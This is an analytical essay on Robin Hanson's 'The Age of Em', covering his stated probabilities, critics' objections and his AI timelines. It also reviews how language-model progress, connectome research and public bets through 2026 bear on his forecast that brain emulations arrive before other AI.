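Hanson attached several probabilities to the book, and they are about different things. Fitch said to him that the book gives odds of less than one in a thousand for a completely accurate forecast, and Hanson didn't dispute it. Alexander quotes two more figures from the book. Hanson gave another in the paperback's preface, which he posted in Overcoming Bias' *Age of Em Paperback*. He also told Horgan that any scenario with at least a 1% chance deserves a book and that ems qualify.

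| Odds | What they are odds of | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.1% | The whole picture is completely accurate | Fitch, describing the book |
| At least 30% | The analysis usefully informs a future situation, if the key assumptions hold | The book, quoted by Slate Star Codex |
| At least 10% | The same, without assuming that they hold | The book, quoted by Slate Star Codex |
| At least 5% | Something like ems come first and the analysis is mostly right | Paperback preface, on Overcoming Bias |
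| At least 1% | The em scenario happens | Horgan |

None of these figures is Hanson's probability that ems will come before de novo AGI. The 5% is a minimum for that probability, because it requires both that ems come first and that the analysis be mostly right. Dividing the 10% by the 30% to get a one-in-three chance that the key assumptions hold would be unreliable, because both numbers are minimums and the analysis might be useful even if some of the assumptions fail.

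The Introduction's guess that ems will come first is a much stronger claim than any of these minimums. A reader could think de novo AGI is far more likely to come first and still agree with Hanson that the book was worth writing. Hanson also gave a loose timeframe rather than a date, telling Horgan that the three technologies ems need would probably all be ready "within roughly a century".

### What the critics attacked

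Alexander, a psychiatrist who recommended the book highly, thought Hanson's case for ems coming first was weak. He complained that Hanson had set aside surveys of hundreds of AI researchers in favour of informal conversations, but apparently hadn't asked any neuroscientists when brain emulation would be ready. Alexander also looked up the paper Hanson cited for the claim that extra research funding brings less than proportionate progress, and found it was about government funding and crop productivity.

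Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias, in *Alexander on Age of Em*, that he claimed more expertise on what would happen if cheap ems were the next big change than on how likely that was. He didn't answer either complaint. He also wrote that Alexander accepted nearly all the book's claims within its main focus, an assessment that seems too generous to the book.

Alexander had disputed what ems would be like. Employers could give them the equivalent of stimulants without the bodily side effects, or control their reward centres directly, and he expected this to produce workers who think only of the task. If so, Hanson's chapters on em friendship, love and leisure are wrong even if ems do come first. Hanson answered that human habits are often useful at work. Breaks make even motivated people more productive, and a wandering mind can notice a problem that a focused one misses. That is a good argument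 against crude tweaks, but ems could experiment on thousands of copies of themselves until they found subtler ones.

Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, objected most strongly to the growth rate. On Econlib he allowed that there might be a 1% chance of ems within a century. But if ems arrived, he thought one in a million was a generous probability for the economy doubling every month, because construction, regulation and natural resources would get in the way. Hanson replied that people could have said the same before farming or industry, and that such obstacles delay the start of a new era. Caplan answered that the faster people try to grow an economy, the more obstacles they meet.

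Hanson's wage argument still holds if Caplan is right about growth, because wages fall because emulations can be copied. His prediction that humans will retire comfortably is more doubtful in that case. A household that spends $3,000 a month needs about $50,000 in savings to live on the returns if the economy doubles every year, but about $780,000 if it doubles every 15 years, as it does now.

Caplan also doubted that humans would keep their property. If each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of taking it, he wrote, the chance over one human year is around 40%. That figure requires about 100 generations in a year. At 1,000 times human speed, a year contains 1,000 subjective years, or 40 generations of 25 years, and the chance is

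1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 18%

Over two years it is about 33%. These numbers are still alarming, although the 0.5% is only an illustration. Hanson answered that he had offered "a reasonable hope" of survival and could guarantee very little, especially about what would follow the em era.

The two economists also disagreed about slavery. Hanson argued that threats of pain work badly on people who have to be creative, and that most workers in history haven't been slaves. Caplan replied that the research on such threats is about workers who can quit, and pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked quickly and well under threat of death. He added that most ems would be copies of a few people, so employers would know very accurately what each em can do, which would make punishment more effective. Hanson added a section on slavery to the paperback.

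This dispute is a problem for Hanson's method as well as for one of his conclusions, because two economists from the same department applied standard economics to the same scenario and disagreed about whether most workers would be free. The risk researcher Seth Baum made a related point in his 2017 review of the book for the journal *Futures*. He welcomed its detail and its use of social science, but thought other authors would reach different conclusions about the same topic.

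Mark Bahner, who said he hadn't read the book, made a simpler objection in a comment on Econlib. He couldn't see why anyone would copy the world's best taxi driver to run a driverless car when specialised software could do the job more cheaply and wouldn't mind how people treated it. He thought the same was true of almost every task.

Hanson told Klein that very different kinds of worker can each keep the jobs they do best, but that ems are so similar to humans that an em who is better at some jobs is probably better at nearly all of them. This explains why ems would replace humans, but not why software wouldn't replace ems. For that, the book relies on the assumption that software will be less than halfway to human level.

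Bahner's taxi example challenges the forecast that ems will come first, but it doesn't refute the book. Ems could still do whatever work the software can't, and competition would still push their wages down to the cost of running them. But if software takes over nearly everything before ems arrive, there will be no em economy to analyse.

### AI as ordinary software

Hanson also planned to study the rival scenario. In May 2015 he wrote George Mason University's *AI As Software Broad Analysis*, a proposal to the Future of Life Institute for a three-year study. The study would assume that human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of software tools, with no single company or government in control. Hanson would collect what economists and engineers know about the cost and value of software, apply it to near-human AI, and perhaps write a second book.

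Hanson expected the transition to be easier to forecast if human-level AI came from other software instead of brain emulations. A partly working brain emulation is worth very little, but other software is already useful below human level, so AI could take over gradually.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began funding the project in June 2016. Its *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016) lists the amount as $277,435, including a small addition in 2017. Open Philanthropy didn't think the scenario was necessarily the most likely one, and its main worry was that advanced AI might be very different from other software. In *AI As Software Grant*, Hanson invited anyone who expected such a difference to describe it in terms that software engineers or economists would recognise.

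The project was a hedge on the scenario, but Hanson hadn't changed his mind about the pace of AI. Two months before the grant, he discussed it with Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson* (2016), the funder thought it possible that a few more advances as important as deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would be enough for AI that could transform society. Hanson thought the brain contains many modules and that most tasks use several of them, so improving any one module does little for the whole.

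Open Philanthropy thought a small number of learning methods might produce the complicated parts of an AI without anyone designing them, even if the finished AI was as complicated as Hanson said. Evidence that brains have many modules doesn't rule this out, because it is evidence about the finished product and doesn't show how much of it people would have to build by hand.

In September 2019, Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said he trusted his informal survey over the larger ones because people give confident, simple answers to abstract questions but remember all the obstacles when asked about their own field. He noted that researchers gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do nearly everything.

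Much of the interview was about whether progress in AI is "lumpy", meaning that it comes in a few big jumps. If AGI depended on a single discovery that might take 200 years, it would still have about a 0.5% chance of arriving next year. If it needed thousands of small advances and researchers had made only half of them, it almost certainly wouldn't arrive that soon. Hanson thought the second case was closer to the truth, because most innovation consists of small improvements and the most cited papers in any field account for only a small share of its citations. Citations are a doubtful measure here, though, because they reflect how researchers assign credit rather than how much each idea improved a working system.

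Hanson discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the best human players at the board game Go. He accepted that its skill looked like a jump when plotted against time, but cited an analysis showing that it was on trend when plotted against computing power. This counters the claim that AlphaGo was a breakthrough, but it also undermines his own timeline. If progress depends on computing power, a forecaster should ask how fast people will add more of it, but in his survey Hanson asked how far a field had come in 20 years.

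Hanson said he would change his mind if he saw single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance. He suggested that researchers build systems with different architectures and different amounts of effort to see how much architecture matters. His view would stand if a better architecture improved performance by 10%, but if it made a system 10 or 100 times better, one team could suddenly pull far ahead. He also said that a major structural difference between human and ape brains would count against his view.

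Hanson proposed looking for signs that AI was beginning to matter in practice by tracking automation across about 800 categories of American jobs, which government surveys had rated for 20 years. Around 25 mundane features of a job predicted half the variation in how automated it was, and these relationships had hardly changed. He acknowledged that the ratings don't separate AI from other machinery. They also reflect a technology only after employers have begun to use it, so they would lag behind a speedup in AI research.

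## How the forecast has fared against language models, 2020 to December 2026

In 2019 Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away. Since then large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text, have become by far the most advanced route to AGI, while nobody has emulated a human brain or even a mouse's. Hanson's forecast that brain emulations (ems) would come first now looks very likely to fail, and his estimate of a century or more for AGI built without copying a brain looks much too long. His estimate of "roughly a century" for ems could still turn out right. His account of an em economy can't be tested until ems exist.

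### Learning from text

In 2008 Hanson compared copying the brain with two alternatives, typing in common sense by hand and waiting for fast enough hardware. He thought the hardware route was unlikely to succeed soon. LLMs came closest to that route, because their developers write a general learning program instead of typing in what the model knows.

Training starts with predicting the next word in a passage. The network gives a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the actual next word a probability *p*, its penalty is −log₂ *p*, so a probability of 50% gives a penalty of 1 and a probability of 1% gives about 6.6. The training program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the penalty slightly smaller, and repeats this over trillions of words. A network can't predict a chemistry textbook well without learning some chemistry, so one simple task produces many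 abilities. Developers then train the model further on people's judgements of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check.

Hanson gave his main reason for expecting ems in August 2013, a few months before the MIRI interview, when he announced a bet on them against Joshua Fox, who had followed MIRI's work since 2005. He compared the human mind to cities, languages and legal codes, which have become so intricately adapted to everything around them that it makes more sense to modify them than to start again. The world economy is adapted to human minds in the same way, so he expected a strong competitive advantage for any new kind of mind that could inherit most of the human mind's detail wholesale.

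Judging by LLMs, Hanson was right that copying detail from humans has an advantage over reinventing it, but wrong that the detail had to come from brain scans. Text records how people write contracts, diagnose faults and apologise to customers, so a network trained on it doesn't have to reinvent these skills. The record is incomplete because people leave much of what they know unwritten, but it is far cheaper to collect than a scan of every cell in a brain.

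### The pace didn't stay constant

Others besides Hanson also expected too little. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared various forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
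|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
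| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts in the table were more bullish than most people's. Todd thought they were still too low, partly from failing to appreciate that on a logarithmic curve a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Hanson's survey question can lead to the same mistake. If a researcher says that a field has covered 5% of the distance to human level, the field may be only four or five doublings away.

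In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

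The horizon grew by 26 hours in 20 months, or 1.3 hours a month. At that constant pace, the remaining 1,973 hours needed to reach 2,000 hours, a working year, would take about 126 years. If the horizon instead keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 2,000 hours after 6.2 more doublings, in less than two years. The tasks changed between the two dates, and a model with a horizon of a working year wouldn't necessarily be an AGI. But the same data can lead to a forecast of more than a century or less than two years, depending on whether the forecaster assumes a constant gain or a constant doubling time. Hanson assumed a constant gain when he estimated two to four centuries.

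Hanson also asked about each subfield separately, which made sense when work on parsing sentences did not help with planning routes. But with LLMs, one network trained in one way improved at translation, programming and mathematics together. This favours Open Philanthropy's side of its 2016 disagreement with Hanson over how much a few learning methods could achieve.

Yudkowsky has since claimed that events have supported his side of their 2008 debate more than Hanson's. He seems right about how much a simple method can achieve. But he also thought a single project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world very quickly. So far, several companies have stayed close together while spending enormous sums on hardware, which is more like what Hanson expected.

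Hanson's argument that most work needs several abilities at once has held up better than his dates. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are harder to train on tasks where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a research direction. A research job that is mostly programming may still depend on a few such choices. This difficulty could delay AGI by years, but it's weak support for a delay of centuries.

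### From a wiring map to a working brain

Brain science has also moved quickly by its own standards. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete connectome, a map of neurons and their connections, for an adult fruit fly's brain. It contains about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. The team had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 of these neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers can compare the wiring with what the cells did. Software now does most of the tracing that Hayworth called the bottleneck in 2014, although people still correct its errors.

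Researchers published the first complete connectome, of a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986. The fly connectome, with 140,000 neurons, came 38 years later, an increase of nearly nine doublings, or one about every 4.3 years. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fly's. That is about 19 more doublings, which at the same pace would take 82 years and produce a human connectome soon after 2100. This is compatible with the "century or so" in Hanson's 2016 book. Two maps are weak evidence of a trend, though, and better tracing software could bring the date forward a lot.

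A connectome isn't enough to make an em, though. It shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each one responds, how the connections change as the animal learns, or how hormones affect the whole system. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years and still can't reproduce everything the worm does.

The fly is a more encouraging case. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used its connectome to simulate its whole brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires if the total crosses a threshold. The number of connections between two neurons sets the signal strength, and the sending neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits the other. When the researchers activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the activity spread to neurons that control feeding, and experiments on living flies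 largely confirmed the simulation's predictions.

The simulation gives every neuron the same electrical properties, so its success supports Hanson's claim that a modeller can leave out most of the biology and still capture the signals. But it captures them only for a few reflexes, such as feeding and grooming. The simulated fly can't learn, and its neurons don't fire until someone stimulates them. An emulated human would have to do a job for years, and nobody knows how much of the missing detail that requires.

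### Bets on which comes first

Hanson's bet with Fox was at even odds. Each side staked whatever $3,000 invested in S&P 500-type funds in August 2013 will be worth when the bet is settled. Hanson wins if most human-level machine intelligence at that point is closely based on brain emulations.

LLMs would count in Fox's favor in his bet with Hanson. Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future* explains that the two men agreed to judge the outcome by whether it was closer to an emulation of the specific cell connections in a particular human brain or to general algorithms like those in AI journals at the time. An LLM contains a great deal of human detail, but it does not copy any particular person's cell connections.

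The bet may not be settled for a long time, because human-level machines must first control more computing power than ordinary humans do, and human brains count as computing power. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a common but very uncertain estimate, eight billion brains do 8 × 10²⁴. A leading AI chip from 2023 does about 10¹⁵, so the machines would need to control roughly one such chip for every person alive.

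Hanson later made a similar bet with the AI researcher Matthew Barnett. It will be settled by whether em-like AI or other AI contributes more to GDP once fewer than 10% of American adults are in the labour force, compared with a little over 60% now. Barnett put the question to forecasters on Metaculus in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*, and in autumn 2024 the 71 who had answered gave Hanson a 3% chance. That is below the minimum of 5% that Hanson gave a more demanding claim in his paperback preface. But the forecasters had little to lose by being wrong about such a distant event.

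Hanson bet that the GPT line of language models would bring in less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. OpenAI, which makes them, took in about $3.7 billion in 2024 alone. The bet was about how soon the technology would be useful enough for people to pay for it, so the result is more direct evidence against his timeline than any benchmark.

### Could the order still be open?

People still dispute whether today's systems are AGI, so Hanson's defenders can argue that neither route has reached human-level AI. No one disputes that brain emulation has yet to arrive. For emulations to come first, progress in other AI would have to stall before human level and stay stalled until emulation is ready, which may take most of a century.

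Hanson has suggested that falling populations might cause such a stall. In a 2025 post, *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, he wrote that transformative AI will probably arrive eventually, but perhaps not before population decline pauses innovation. That wouldn't help ems much, because the pause would also delay brain scanning and cell models. The post mentions *The Age of Em* as an example of thinking about transformative AI in advance, but doesn't predict that ems will come first.

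The post is mainly about economic effects. "GPT" in its title means general purpose technology, the economists' term for inventions such as steam, electricity and the personal computer. Businesses took decades to get full value from these because they had to reorganise around them. Hanson expected AI to follow the same course and wrote that "it will take decades for AI to have big econ impact". He also saw the current boom as the latest in a series of booms in share prices and enthusiasm for automation, with earlier ones ending around 1929, 1973 and 2000. He said he wasn't following the technical details as closely as he had in the 1980s and didn't need to.

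Hanson has been right about the economy so far. Todd, who thinks nearly everyone underestimated AI, agrees that it hasn't yet had large effects on GDP or employment. Annualised revenue of $100 billion is huge for two young companies but only about 0.3% of US GDP. Hanson's comparison with steam engines is flawed, though, because steam engines couldn't help a factory owner reorganise the factory. If AI agents can do some of the reorganising, the delay before AI has large economic effects could be much shorter, and people who wait for GDP statistics will notice the change late.

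Others have also bet on this question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes an August 2026 bet on whether US output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other staked $240,000 that it won't. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. Caplan has separately bet that world output won't rise more than 30% above its previous peak in any year before 2043, and Metaculus forecasters gave him an 88% chance of winning.

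Even the optimists expect much slower growth than in Hanson's em economy. At 15% a year, output doubles in about five years, while an economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. No one can test Hanson's prediction yet, but a modest effect from LLMs isn't evidence against it, because his argument required machines that can replace workers completely.

Hanson's work on the scenario in which other AI comes first has held up better than his forecast that brain emulations would. LLMs became useful while still well below human level, as he had expected of AI in his 2015 grant proposal, but they came from training rather than from the slow accumulation of hand-written tools he had in mind.

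### Are LLM agents like ems?

An LLM agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, can be copied, like an em. Once a company has trained a good one, it can run as many copies as it has hardware for. Hanson's wage argument should then apply, and the price of the work should fall to the cost of running a copy.

For now, that argument is missing the cost of mistakes. An em copied from a reliable accountant would be about as reliable as the accountant. Someone who uses an agent often has to check its work. Let *c* be the cost of one attempt, *v* the cost of checking it and *q* the chance that it succeeds. If the agent tries again after each failure, and the attempts are independent, the expected cost of a finished task is

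(*c* + *v*) / *q*

Suppose a task takes a person three hours at $20 an hour, for a total of $60. An agent can attempt it for $2 and succeeds half the time. If a person needs half an hour to check each attempt, each success costs an average of (2 + 10) / 0.5 = $24, and the agent takes the job. If checking takes two hours, the average is (2 + 40) / 0.5 = $84, and the person keeps the job. Even if the agent were free to run, the cost would be $80.

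This could explain why agents have changed programming, where a computer can run the tests, faster than they have changed work that depends on judgement. It also means human wages won't fall with the price of computing until agents are reliable or something cheaper than a person can check them. If wages do fall this way across nearly all jobs, Hanson's advice that everyone should own assets or insurance beforehand applies just as well without ems.

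The rest of the em economy applies less well to language models. Ems would earn and spend wages, but an AI agent owns nothing, so the proceeds of its work go to its owner and customers. If only a few companies own the best models, they may be able to charge well above the running cost. Hanson's chapters on friendship, leisure and retirement depend on workers who remember being human, whereas an LLM has learned how people describe such things without having lived a human life.

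Hanson's assumption that nobody can usefully redesign the workers also fails for LLMs, which developers redesign all the time and replace within months. An economist repeating his analysis for agents would have to forecast what the workers will be like as well as how many there will be.
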